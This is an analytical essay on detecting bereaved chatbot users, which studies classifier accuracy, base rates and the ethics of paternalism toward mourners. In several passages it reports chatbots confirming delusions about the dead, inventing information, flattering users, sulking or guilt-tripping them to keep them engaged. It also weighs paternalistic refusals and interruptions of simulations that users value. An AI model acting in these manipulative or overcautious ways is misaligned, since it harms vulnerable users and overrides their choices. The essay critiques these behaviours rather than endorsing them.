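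Software can recognise a stated loss fairly well, though not by keywords alone. In *Analyzing the Engagement of Social Relationships During Life Event Shocks*, Choi, Jurgens and Romero (2023) searched Twitter for posts that combined a phrase such as "passed away" with a recent date and a close relationship. They found 69,707 posts, but only 22% reported the recent death of someone close to the writer.

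They then labelled 1,000 of the posts by hand and trained a language model on them. In each of five further rounds, they labelled the posts the model had classified with the least confidence and retrained it. The final model scored 0.92 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found).

That score is probably too high. If 22% of the posts were genuine, there were about 15,200 to find, yet Choi and colleagues kept 22,870. Either the 22% is too low or at least a third of the posts they kept were not genuine. The model also saw only posts that matched the keywords, so the score doesn't account for deaths that people described in other words. Current language models are much more capable than the one in this study and should rarely miss a plainly stated death.

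A need for help is harder to recognise than grief because it depends on how the person is sleeping, eating and working, and on who else is around. Much of this never appears in a chat, and researchers have to decide how to classify what does. The coding rules in *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) separate a mention of someone's suicide from a description of what a bereaved person is going through, so "RIP" and a name does not count as such a description. If a post shows both suffering and coping, the rules label it as coping. A provider that copied this rule could miss that a widow needed help if she wrote that she was back at work but had barely slept since the funeral.

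Models can distinguish ordinary grief from a disorder when someone gives them the relevant facts. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, one model told a clinician who asked about uncomplicated bereavement that the symptoms were within the expected range and that no formal psychotherapy was needed. Users seldom describe themselves so completely, and a mourner who says they are managing in March may not be managing in June. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle high-risk mental health conversations, warns that a conversation can become unsafe when a model fails to return to an ambiguous remark or keeps giving the same advice after the user's circumstances have changed.

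### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues of about 1.5 million conversations that people had with its chatbot, Claude, during one week of December 2025. The study measured how often users seemed vulnerable. It also examined how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential.

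They also rated four conditions that might make it more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. They define vulnerability to include mental health crises, social isolation, and significant life transitions. They did not count bereaved users, but their summary of one group of severely vulnerable users lists bereavement among the causes.

To protect privacy, software rather than people read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on every scale.

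Under the instructions for rating vulnerability, the model should give more weight to a user's distress than to the event itself, and should lower the rating if the user has good support. Someone who is heartbroken three weeks after a breakup but keeps seeing friends counts as mildly vulnerable. A parent who is falling apart after a child's leukaemia diagnosis counts as moderately vulnerable, and suicidal thoughts make the rating severe. A recent widow who was coping with her sister's help would probably count as mildly vulnerable. That seems right, because treating every death as an emergency would make it impossible to identify the people in most trouble.

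About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and about 2% showed moderate or severe vulnerability. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) showed severe potential for distorting reality, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. One hypothetical example used to define this level is an AI assuring a user that their dead mother's messages are real and that they should follow her financial advice.

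These rates are low, but chatbots have many users. At 100 million conversations a day, about 300,000 would involve severe vulnerability and about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorting reality.

Users who were more vulnerable also had more conversations with disempowerment potential. Some of this link could arise because people in a crisis may ask for more advice, or because the same model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment potential and made mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also describe about 50 conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Some of these users believed that people who had died were alive and stalking them. The summary does not show whether these users were grieving.

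To check the ratings, one person scored 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would do so for every rating except "severe".

An error of one level can matter a great deal for grief, because it could mean rating a widow who is coping as one who is not. The check also deliberately included many severe cases, so it cannot show how often a severe rating is wrong in ordinary use. In a separate test, the first model discarded about 9% of the conversations that showed moderate or severe vulnerability, attachment, dependence or deference to the AI.

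Users' approval did not help identify the harmful conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

A provider shouldn't use satisfaction scores to judge how well its chatbot treats mourners. People choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Mourners may also rate a bad reply highly. For example, a woman whose chatbot tells her that her dead father is reaching out to her may well press thumbs-up.

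The study's most serious limitation for grief is that it considered each conversation separately. Suppose a man mentions his wife's funeral on Monday and asks on Thursday whether it is worth cooking for one. Neither conversation is alarming, but together they suggest he may be struggling. Researchers also can't tell from a single conversation whether he recovered or acted on what Claude told him.

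### Detecting overreliance in longer histories

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed longer records, using 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They labelled 14 behaviours that could indicate emotional overreliance, including deferring to the AI about one's own feelings, claiming that only the AI can meet a need, and seeing no reason to talk to other people.

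At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but in only about 10% of users' messages. The researchers found harm that they could link to the chatbot in 12 histories (10.5%). Most users with signs of overreliance therefore showed no visible harm, though the researchers could not count harm that users never mentioned.

The most common behaviour was sharing one's private life. A widow who spends an evening telling a chatbot about her marriage would probably receive that label, though she may be doing what bereaved people often find helpful. Nguyen and colleagues say that disclosure and attachment are not harmful in themselves, and recommend looking for behaviours that recur and occur together.

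Open-source language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours to the researchers' standard in at least one setup. The researchers chose the best of many setups using the same conversations on which they scored it, which inflates the results. No setup detected the other two behaviours, returning compulsively to the chatbot and having no need to talk to others, which were also the rarest, with one and five examples. Both would matter a great deal for a mourner who was withdrawing from her family.

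The tests also made the behaviours much more common than they are in practice, with one real example for every four other messages. Emotional dependence on the AI appeared in 1.4% of users' messages, and the best detector for it had an F1 score of 0.78. If its precision and recall were both 78%, it wrongly flagged 5.5% of the other messages in the test. At those rates, in 10,000 ordinary messages it would find 109 of the 140 that showed dependence and wrongly flag about 540 others, so only one flag in six would be right. The true proportion of correct flags may be higher, because half of the test's other messages showed a different sign of overreliance and were deliberately difficult.

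### Cases that mislead a detector

A classifier can mistake fiction for real distress. A novelist, for example, may spend weeks writing in the voice of a grieving son. Anthropic's classifier rated one group of role-play conversations as moderately vulnerable because the characters were suicidal or abused. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem by identifying 41 purely role-play histories by hand and removing them, which a provider with millions of users cannot do. Ignoring all fiction would also be a mistake, because two of the users in Anthropic's role-play group disclosed real distress or were using the story to work through a trauma. A conversation with a simulation of a dead father can also look just like role-play.

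**A death long ago.** A user who writes "My dad died when I was nine" may be drafting the first line of a college application. Choi and colleagues kept only posts about recent deaths, which suited a study of how friends respond to bad news. The same filter would have excluded Daskalov, Nolan and Ms. A, whose losses were not recent.

"I said goodbye to Max last night" could refer to a brother, a dog or a companion chatbot. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) measured users' grief over changed or discontinued AI companions with a list of words drawn from more than 50,000 posts in ordinary grief forums. People evidently describe losing an AI companion in much the same language as other grief. Mistaking one kind of loss for another does little harm if the chatbot only becomes gentler, since someone who has lost a dog may want that too, but it does more harm if the chatbot recommends a support group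 for widows.

A nurse who tells a chatbot "We lost her at six and her husband wouldn't let go of her hand" is describing a patient's death. She is not bereaved in the usual sense, though she may still be upset and want to talk. If the provider stored a note that she had lost someone close, the note would be wrong, and after a month with many deaths on the ward, her record might list a dozen lost relatives.

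When family members share an account, a chatbot may not be able to tell from the text who is typing. A widower may keep using an account his wife set up, so the chatbot greets him by her name. In another family, a mother talks about her husband's death at night, and her son does his homework on the same account in the afternoon. A chatbot that responds to the current conversation will make fewer mistakes in these cases than one that relies on a stored label.

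### How many flags would be right

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users and 3% of them have recently lost someone close. The 3% is a reasonable assumption. In 2020 the sociologist Ashton Verdery and colleagues estimated that each COVID-19 death in the United States left about nine close relatives bereaved. If other deaths are similar, around 8% of Americans lose a close relative each year, and 3% do so in four or five months.

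Suppose also that the provider's detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the recently bereaved, and a specificity of 97%, meaning that it correctly leaves 97% of everyone else alone. The calculation runs as follows:

- Of the 30,000 bereaved users, the detector flags 24,000 and misses 6,000.
- Of the 970,000 other users, it wrongly flags 3%, which is 29,100.
- It therefore flags 53,100 users, and 45% of the flags are right.

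More than half the flags are wrong because users who are not bereaved far outnumber those who are. This is the effect of the base rate, which is how common a condition is among everyone screened.

If prolonged grief disorder affects 6.9% of the bereaved users whom the detector correctly flags, then 1,656 people have it, or about 3% of everyone flagged. The 6.9% is a rough approximation, because nobody can receive the diagnosis in the first six months. The figure also leaves out people who need help for another reason, such as depression. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

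| Assumption changed | Flags that are right | Flagged users with the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 3.1% |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 49% | 3.4% |
| Specificity of 99% | 71% | 4.9% |
| Specificity of 90% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 1% of users recently bereaved | 21% | 1.5% |
| 10% of users recently bereaved | 75% | 5.2% |
| A detector that makes no mistakes | 100% | 6.9% |

Reducing false alarms improves the results much more than finding more of the bereaved users, which barely helps. But even a perfect detector of bereavement would mostly find people without the disorder, because most mourners don't have it. Knowing who died can be more useful than a better detector. Among bereaved parents, the median rate of the disorder was 29%, so a user who says her child has died is much more likely to need specialist help than the average mourner.

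A specificity of 97% for each user is also harder to achieve than it sounds. If the detector checks every conversation separately and wrongly flags 3% of them, a user who is not bereaved has a 46% chance of at least one false flag after 20 conversations (1 − 0.97²⁰), assuming the errors are independent. In practice, the errors would probably cluster among users such as novelists and nurses, who would be flagged more often, while other users would be flagged less.

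### When a flag justifies a change

Whether 3% is enough depends on what the provider does with the flag. Let p be the probability that a flagged user has the need in question. Let B be the benefit of acting when the need is real, and C the cost to the user of acting when it is not. (In Learned Hand's formula for negligence, B stood for the burden of a precaution, which is closer to C here.)

Acting brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the provider should act when

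p > C / (B + C).

If a needless change harms a user one-fiftieth as much as a needed one helps, the threshold for making the change is a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, that it is needed. The ratios below are assumptions.

| Cost to benefit | Threshold | A change that might have this ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1:50 | 2% | Gentler wording |
| 1:10 | 9% | Suggesting grief therapy |
| 1:1 | 50% | Interrupting a simulation of the deceased |

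Only 3.1% of the people flagged have the disorder, so only the mildest change is justified. At the 1:10 ratio, acting on every flag would bring a total of 16,560 units of benefit to the 1,656 people with the disorder and one unit of harm to each of the other 51,444. Even if the detector identified bereavement perfectly, the share of flagged people with the disorder would be below the 9% threshold.

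The right value of p depends on the purpose of the change. Therapy for severe grief mainly helps people who have a disorder, but a pause in sales offers could help anyone who has just lost someone. For the pause, p is 45%, which is well above the 9% threshold and just below the 50% one.

The answer to a simple question can raise the probability that a flagged user has the disorder much more than a better detector can. Suppose the chatbot asks flagged users how they have been coping, and the answers suggest trouble for 80% of those with the disorder and 10% of the others. That leaves 1,325 people with the disorder and 5,144 without it, so the probability rises from 3% to 20%. The chatbot can then reasonably mention specialist help. These numbers are invented, and some people will say they are fine when they aren't, but a considerate friend would ask too.

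Nguyen and colleagues argue that a provider should need more evidence for responses that are more intrusive and consequential. The rule gives the same result as long as the benefit stays the same. But when a reply might prevent a suicide, the benefit is so large that the threshold can be low even for a fairly intrusive response. Nguyen and colleagues add that automated detection alone should not justify high-stakes intervention, and that users and experts should help set the thresholds. Their involvement is sensible because a company might count its own lost revenue as a cost or overlook how humiliating a mistaken intervention can be.

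The rule also can't help the 6,000 bereaved users the detector missed. At the same rate of 6.9%, about 414 of them would have the disorder. The missed users would still benefit from safeguards that apply to everyone, such as a ban on guilt appeals.

### Errors across languages and cultures

A detector can be accurate on average and still fail particular groups, and its evaluators may not have tested it on those groups. Anthropic's researchers validated their ratings only on English conversations, and Nguyen and colleagues studied only English-speaking adults.

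English speakers use euphemisms for death, such as "we lost Dad" or "she's gone", and other languages have their own. Chinese speakers commonly say that someone who has died has "left", which a poor translation could turn into a breakup or a trip. Customs can mislead a detector too. A family that brings food to a grandfather's grave every spring may write about him warmly and in the present tense 20 years after his death.

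Suppose the detector's sensitivity in a second language is only 50% and its specificity 90%. If the same 3% of users are bereaved, it would miss half of them, and only 13% of its flags would be correct. Speakers of that language would get less help and more needless interruptions.

Research on depression suggests that such gaps can occur within a single language. In 2024, Sunny Rai and colleagues found that frequent use of "I" was associated with depression among white Facebook users in the United States but not among Black users. Their models also predicted depression less well for Black users, even when trained only on Black users' posts. Collecting more data from a neglected group may therefore not be enough if people in that group express distress in ways the model doesn't detect, or don't express it online.

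Some inequality remains even when a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone, because older people are more likely to be recently bereaved than younger people. If 10% of one group and 1% of another were bereaved, such a detector could be right in 75% of its flags in the first group and 21% in the second. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that no imperfect test can have the same error rates and the same share of correct flags in two groups whose base rates differ. A provider therefore has to decide whether equal error rates or equal shares of correct flags matter more.

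This hardly matters if the provider only makes its wording gentler. Before doing anything more intrusive, it should measure both kinds of error separately in each language it serves. In languages where it has not, it can respond only to losses that users state plainly.

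## The moral case for treating grieving users differently, and the charge of paternalism

Even a provider that could detect grief without error would still have to decide whether to treat a grieving user differently. A moral argument for doing so, which doesn't depend on any law, has five premises:

1. Bereavement raises the risk of certain harms.
2. A chatbot provider can foresee this.
3. The product invites people to rely on it.
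4. The provider can lower the risk at modest cost.
5. Anyone who invites reliance from people at raised risk owes them added care.

If all five premises are true, providers owe grieving users extra care. Each premise is open to objection, and answering the objections limits what providers can be required to do.

### Risk, foresight, reliance and cost

Mourners can be at raised risk as a group even though most of them adapt without help. This is one reply to a critic who complains that the first premise treats ordinary sorrow as a hazard. Trouble coping is also common. In *Exploring Functional Impairment in Light of Prolonged Grief Disorder*, 831 of 1,622 bereaved people reported that their functioning was impaired overall.

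It is harder to explain why a chatbot company owes grieving users special care. A bakery also serves widows, and few people think it owes them special care. The argument therefore depends on harms that a chatbot can reduce or worsen, such as withdrawal from friends, emotional dependence, false beliefs about the dead and commercial pressure. There is little direct evidence that bereaved chatbot users suffer these harms, so the first premise is plausible but unproven.

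A provider can object to the second premise by saying that it does not know which users will come to harm. Voinea and colleagues answer that a company can foresee that some users will form one-sided attachments, even if it cannot predict which ones. That is a good reason to build safeguards for everyone, but a weaker reason to single anyone out, because doing so requires knowing something about that person. Usually the provider learns that a user is bereaved only when she says that someone has died.

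The third premise is truer of some products than others. If a man buys an assistant for spreadsheets and starts confiding in it, the company has hardly lured him into doing so. Many users also know that they are pretending. Krueger and Osler's *Communing with the dead online* compares talking to a simulation of the deceased with a game of make-believe.

But people can rely heavily on something they know is make-believe, and some products encourage them to. Voinea and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday", which draws on the obligation people feel toward friends. The chat window also looks like the one users text their friends in. A provider that avoids such features invites less reliance and therefore owes users less.

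As for the fourth premise, nobody has tested the available safeguards on bereaved users, so a provider can't be sure that they lower the risk at all. Some of the burden also falls on users, who may lose comfort or feel patronised. Removing guilt appeals doesn't burden the user, so the premise is easy to accept for changes like that. It gets weaker as the changes become more intrusive, and it can't support closing down a simulation that a widow values.

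### Why reliance creates a duty

The fifth premise is the argument's central moral claim. The philosopher Robert Goodin offers a foundation for it in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), where he argues that we owe special duties to our children, friends and clients because they are vulnerable to our choices, whether or not anyone made a promise.

Goodin argues that a person is always vulnerable to somebody in particular, and to a particular harm. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on his book, quotes his view that "your special ability to help" places the duty on you. A widow whose simulated husband exists only on one company's servers is vulnerable to that company in a way she isn't to her bank or neighbours. Since Goodin thinks the duty grows with the power to affect someone's interests, the company owes her more as she depends on it more.

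Goodin also says that exploitation becomes easy when one side controls something that the other needs and can't get elsewhere. A simulation of a dead husband fits this description closely, unlike a general assistant, which most users could replace with a competitor's in an afternoon.

According to *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, the main rival to Goodin's theory is the view that special duties come only from commitments people choose to make. On this view, a company would owe its users only the conversation it promised. Goodin replies with examples from the professions. As *Professional Responsibilities* explains, he thinks a doctor's duties rest on the patient's vulnerability and go beyond what the two agreed.

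The argument about chatbots doesn't depend on whether all special duties are voluntary. Its fifth premise covers only those who invite reliance, and a company chooses to do that. Someone who believes that all special duties are voluntary can treat this invitation as the commitment that creates the duty.

This restriction also avoids a weakness in Goodin's theory. He holds that what matters is who can help, not how a person became vulnerable. On that view, the maker of a weather app that happened to detect a user's grief might owe her support. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, side with the philosopher Eva Kittay, who argued that how a person became vulnerable does matter. A chatbot company may have caused the widow's dependence on its product, and it owes her much more for that than for her husband's death, which it didn't cause.

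### When protection does harm

Rogers and colleagues distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from being human, with a body that can fail and a need for other people. Anyone who loves someone is vulnerable to grief in this sense.

Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances, such as a recent death, and may be brief or lasting. How long it lasts depends partly on money and support. Rogers and colleagues describe a flooded family who may recover within weeks if they are insured but may never recover if they are destitute.

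Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships and unjust institutions, and sometimes from measures meant to protect people. Rogers and colleagues illustrate it with Australia's response to a 2007 report on the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities. The report had stressed local control, but the federal government restricted how families in those communities could spend their welfare payments and suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act. A review board later found that people felt hurt and betrayed, and that their resistance had undercut the measures.

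A chatbot company's safeguards for mourners could fail for similar reasons, though nothing it does to them is comparable in scale. If it labels every bereaved user as fragile and decides for them what they may talk about, some will hide the death or move to a service with no safeguards. The sudden closure of companion features in China did this kind of harm more directly.

Overprotection has already affected research on grief. *Bereaved parents' experiences of research participation* reports that taking part in studies usually doesn't harm bereaved parents, but ethics committees may hesitate to approve such studies because they assume it does. *Exploring experiences of supports for suicide bereavement in Ireland* cites findings that between 2 and 22% of participants bereaved by suicide had a negative or upsetting experience, which some of them still found helpful. The same caution could delay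 trials of whether chatbots help mourners.

Rogers and colleagues conclude that protection should restore people's ability to run their own lives, and that it works best when those people have a say in it. By this standard, a chatbot provides added care when it helps a widow get through paperwork she has been dreading or reminds her of a plan she made herself, but not when it decides for her how she ought to grieve.

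### What counts as paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely to make that adult happier or better off. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, an influential essay from the early 1970s, defines paternalism as limiting someone's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's own good, the kind of interference Mill rejected.

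Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that people know their own feelings and circumstances better than any official does, so interference usually goes wrong. This applies with some force to a company that has read a widow's messages and knows almost nothing else about her marriage. The second argument is that choosing has value in itself. Mill writes that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode". On this view, interference would wrong the widow even if the company were right about her.

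Philosophers who accept some paternalism disagree about how much. Suppose a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, perhaps without knowing about the damage, and there is no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows. If he does know and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go, while a hard paternalist might still hold him back.

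Joel Feinberg, who wrote *Legal Paternalism*, is the best-known defender of the soft view. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes him as saying that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it has to step in briefly to find out whether it is.

Dworkin's later article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paternalism* (2002), gives three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it is done without their consent, and the only reason for it is the belief that it will do them good. Most safeguards for grieving users don't meet all three. Gentler wording doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy, and a ban on guilt appeals restricts only the company.

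Ending a widow's simulation against her will, for her own good, is clearly paternalistic. If the company ends it because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, the third condition isn't met and the act isn't paternalistic by this definition. But she loses the same conversations either way, so the company deserves little credit for avoiding the label.

Dworkin would allow more interference than Feinberg would. He thinks sensible people would agree in advance to some restraints on themselves, much as they buy insurance. His best examples are decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, especially when people make them in great fear or depression. He suggests a waiting period for these decisions. He also writes, "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty", and he wants the authorities to carry a heavy burden of proof and use the least restrictive measure that works.

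That ratio can be applied to the rule that a provider should act on a flag when the probability of a real need is greater than C / (B + C). If one unjust restraint is at least as bad as two ruined lives, C is at least twice B, and the probability has to exceed two-thirds. In the earlier example, only 45% of flagged users were recently bereaved, so the flags could not justify restraining anyone, even if every bereaved user needed it. Dworkin was writing about laws, though, and a chatbot's refusal is much milder, so a provider could reasonably set a lower threshold for mild measures.

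### Whether grief impairs choice

Soft paternalism would allow providers to intervene widely if grief made people's choices involuntary. There is some evidence that grief affects thinking. *The Impact of Suicide Bereavement on Educational and Occupational Functioning* analysed accounts from 460 bereaved adults, who commonly described trouble with concentration and motivation. One student said he could stare at the same page all day.

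The evidence from tests of memory and attention is more limited. *Widowhood Impairs Emotional Cognition Among Elderly* found that widowed older people were less efficient at visual search. They also had trouble keeping sad or angry material in mind, but only if they had a high level of emotional problems.

In *Why do mothers never stop grieving for their deceased children?*, bereaved mothers remembered fewer words from a list than a comparison group, but they did no worse on a general screening test, on working memory or on verbal fluency. The study was tiny, with only seven people in one analysis.

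None of these studies measured whether bereaved people make worse decisions, though financial advisers often assume that they do. In *Tips for Managing Money After the Loss of a Spouse* (2025), FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warns against hasty financial decisions just after a spouse's death. Its earlier *Managing Money Through Grief* says that decision-making abilities "may be compromised".

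The Los Angeles Times' *Here are 3 time-sensitive money tasks for new widows and widowers* (2024) notes that widowed people are often told to put off major decisions for a year or more. This is sensible advice, but it isn't evidence that grieving people are impaired, and waiting has its own risks. The article lists tasks that can't wait, such as drawing up a new budget, and cites research in which survivors' income fell by an average of 37% in the three years after the death. An assistant that talked a widow out of every decision could harm her.

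Doctors and lawyers don't treat distress as incompetence. A person in distress can still have the four abilities that clinicians commonly assess. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) lists them: understanding the relevant information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, reasoning about it and expressing a choice.

Society also leaves serious decisions to people in the first hours of grief. Hospitals ask relatives about organ donation because the decision is theirs to make. The relatives interviewed for *Decision making on organ donation* found it hard to focus when the request came straight after the news that a loved one had died or was about to die.

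*Ethical Issues in Bereavement Research with Minors* reports that some researchers have worried about whether newly bereaved people can validly consent to studies. The more common view, given in *Systematic Early Intervention for Bereaved*, is that being distressed is different from being unable to decide, and that mourners are already making complicated decisions about the funeral.

If grief mostly makes it harder to concentrate and remember, a chatbot should make choices easier to follow. It can put the options in writing, repeat what the user asked it to remember, and mention which decisions can wait, while leaving the decision to the user. But someone who has come to believe that her dead brother is sending her instructions is more like the man who doesn't know about the bridge, and even Feinberg would let others step in briefly.

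A user who chooses to talk to a chatbot tonight can also easily stop tomorrow. Dworkin's waiting period is much better suited to decisions such as permanently deleting a simulation at 2 a.m. or paying for 20 years of it in the week of the funeral. The provider could turn off the simulation at once but let the user restore it within a month, and could offer a refund within the same period.

### A widower who prefers his chatbot

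Imagine a retired teacher whose wife died 14 months ago. He sleeps and eats well, and he knows his companion chatbot is software. His friends invite him to lunch on Thursdays, but he has stopped going because they talk about golf and he would rather talk to the chatbot about his wife.

Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes between judging someone mistaken by his own standards and judging him mistaken only by somebody else's. If the teacher said in the spring that he wanted to get back to his old friends, the chatbot can remind him and ask whether he still does. If he says he has changed his mind, only an outsider's standard is left, and Feinberg's view requires the chatbot to drop the subject.

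A hard paternalist would reply that isolation is bad for him whatever he thinks. That may be true, but the provider would struggle to show that sending him to lunch would help. The widowed Australians saw more of their friends and relatives after their spouses died but remained lonely.

A better reason to hesitate is that the chatbot may have shaped his preference. Dworkin quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's complaint that Mill credited everyone with the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires are fairly fixed and hard to stimulate artificially. The teacher's desires may be less fixed if his chatbot has flattered him for a year and responded sulkily whenever he left.

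The provider can address this without overruling him by stopping the chatbot from flattering him or acting hurt. If he still prefers the chatbot to golf, he is entitled to that preference.

### A user who refuses referrals

A woman whose son died tells her assistant never to suggest counselling again. She has tried it twice and hated it. The assistant should agree to stop, since she has heard and understood the suggestion.

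She asked the assistant never to raise the subject of help, but she made that request with her present circumstances in mind and probably wasn't thinking of a night when she might want to die. If she becomes suicidal, the assistant should raise it despite her instruction, for much the same reason that the soft paternalist stops the man at the bridge.

Most cases will fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a year later she writes that she hasn't left the house for weeks. The assistant could say that it remembers her request and ask whether it still stands. The question is about her wishes, and she can end the discussion with a one-word answer.

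Research with bereaved parents suggests that asking is usually welcome, but not always. In *Doing challenging research studies in a patient-centred way*, researchers asked six bereaved parents whether a medical trial should approach parents like them about using a dead child's data. Five said it should. The sixth did not want a letter to remind her of "when I was in that bad place". Six people are too few to establish a proportion, but the exception is a good reason for an assistant to ask rarely and briefly.

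### A daughter who talks to her mother every night

The third case is a 35-year-old woman who talks to a simulation of her mother every night before bed. Whether this is bad for her depends partly on whether grief is worth having.

Several ancient philosophers saw little value in grief. Voinea (2024), in *On Grief and Griefbots*, recalls that Socrates scolded his friends for weeping at his approaching death, and that Seneca allowed tears but no wailing. Epictetus advised parents to remind themselves, when kissing their child, that the child was mortal. If grief is only pain, and a chatbot simulating the dead eases it, a grieving daughter does nothing wrong by using one.

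Modern philosophers have viewed grief more favorably. Krueger and Osler report Shelly Kagan's argument that it is better to be pained by the death of someone you love than to be indifferent to it. Michael Cholbi thinks grief is a source of self-knowledge, because the people we love help make us who we are, and after they die we have to work out who we are without them. Like Bowlby, Voinea sees grief as slowly learning that someone is gone. A simulation that answers every night could interrupt that learning.

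Two other philosophers, Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben, fear that mourners will stop remembering the dead and start replacing them. Krueger and Osler reply that a simulation is a poor replacement and that its users know this. The daughter can tell it about her day, but it has no experiences to share in return. They think this imbalance keeps reminding her that her mother is gone, while the familiar voice helps her build a changed relationship with her mother. Voinea also allows that the conversations might bring back the person the daughter used to be around her mother.

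Krueger and Osler's reply depends on the imbalance staying obvious. A chatbot can easily invent a morning in the garden or a quarrel with a neighbour, and companies have a reason to let it because, as Krueger and Osler warn, a company paid by use has an incentive to sustain grief. Their defence is convincing for a simulation that stays within what the daughter knows, but much less convincing for one that invents daily events.

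Even if Cholbi is right, it doesn't follow that a provider may take the simulation away. Making the daughter grieve so that she will know herself better would impose a goal on her that she hasn't chosen. Mourners have long disagreed about how to grieve, and a software company is badly placed to settle that disagreement.

Stokes argues that the simulation wrongs the mother by using her as a means to make someone else feel better. This objection isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't depend on what is good for her daughter. If the mother said before she died that she didn't want to be simulated, the provider could refuse for her sake.

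Without such a wish, talking every night isn't enough to justify interfering, since some people pray every night. The provider should pay attention if the daughter seems to forget that she is talking to a simulation, or if she says she wants to stop and can't. In the second case, a limit would help her do what she already wants, and Dworkin does not object to that in principle. Lindemann's worry about a company's power over such a user is another reason to make leaving easy.

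### Whether leaving the product alone is neutral

Defenders of safeguards often reply to the charge of paternalism that the product already influences its users. Its designers decided how the chatbot says goodbye, whether it sends notifications and what it remembers. If they designed those features to keep people talking, then a company that leaves those features unchanged when a user's husband dies is still influencing her.

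The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein made this argument about choices in general. They define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose without forbidding anything or changing economic incentives much. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so the manager influences what the students eat whether or not she means to, and on their view she may as well put the fruit there.

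The argument works well against engagement features. Removing a chatbot's plea to stay doesn't limit the user's liberty, because she can still stay as long as she likes. The company also can't defend the plea by saying that users like the product, because Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values.

Some influence on a grieving user is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every influence acceptable. A chatbot that quietly became duller each evening to send a widow back to her friends would be manipulating her too. Dworkin's encyclopedia article suggests that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if they would reject its influence on finding out about it. The widow would probably be annoyed to discover that the chatbot had been dull on purpose, but she would be less likely to object if it said, "You told me you missed your sister, so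 I thought I'd mention her."

Providers may lose little by being open about defaults. The article cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care by George Loewenstein and colleagues, in which telling people that a default was there to influence them did not weaken its effect. A provider could therefore tell users that it has paused sales offers because they mentioned a death, and expect most of them to leave the pause in place.

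How far this argument applies also depends on the product. Voinea and colleagues infer from financial incentives that companies design chatbots to hold people's attention, and the audit of five companion platforms supports this inference for companion chatbots. In a general assistant without such features, there is less influence to counteract, so any new nudge needs its own justification.

### Consent in advance, opt-outs and limits

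A provider can avoid much of the conflict by asking users in advance what limits they want. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged for release when he heard the Sirens. The crew respected his earlier wishes by refusing to release him. Similarly, a widower could tell his chatbot on a calm afternoon to end their conversations at midnight, even if he objects at the time.

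A limit that a widower sets on his own chatbot use has to hold when he wants to break it. If he can cancel it with one tap, it is only a reminder, but a limit he can't cancel at all could lock him out on the anniversary of his wife's death. British gambling sites compromise by letting customers lower a deposit limit immediately but making them wait 24 hours to raise it. A chatbot could let the widower choose at the start between a firm limit with a similar delay and a soft one he can override.

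Asking people before anyone has died is harder. A company could ask users about grief at sign-up, but most would click past the question, and those who answered would be guessing. Mill generally trusted people to judge their own interests from present experience, but he trusted them much less when they tried to bind themselves irrevocably before they had any. A healthy 40-year-old who ticks "never let me simulate my husband" doesn't know what she will want at 60. Her answer should therefore be a default that she can change later, perhaps after a short delay.

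With an opt-out, the provider switches a safeguard on and lets the user switch it off. This protects people who would never look for the setting, but it also gives the company a lot of influence, because many users will keep whatever the company chose. An opt-out suits changes that hardly anyone would mind, such as a pause in promotions after a death. A safeguard that takes away something users value, such as late-night conversation, should stay off until they ask for it.

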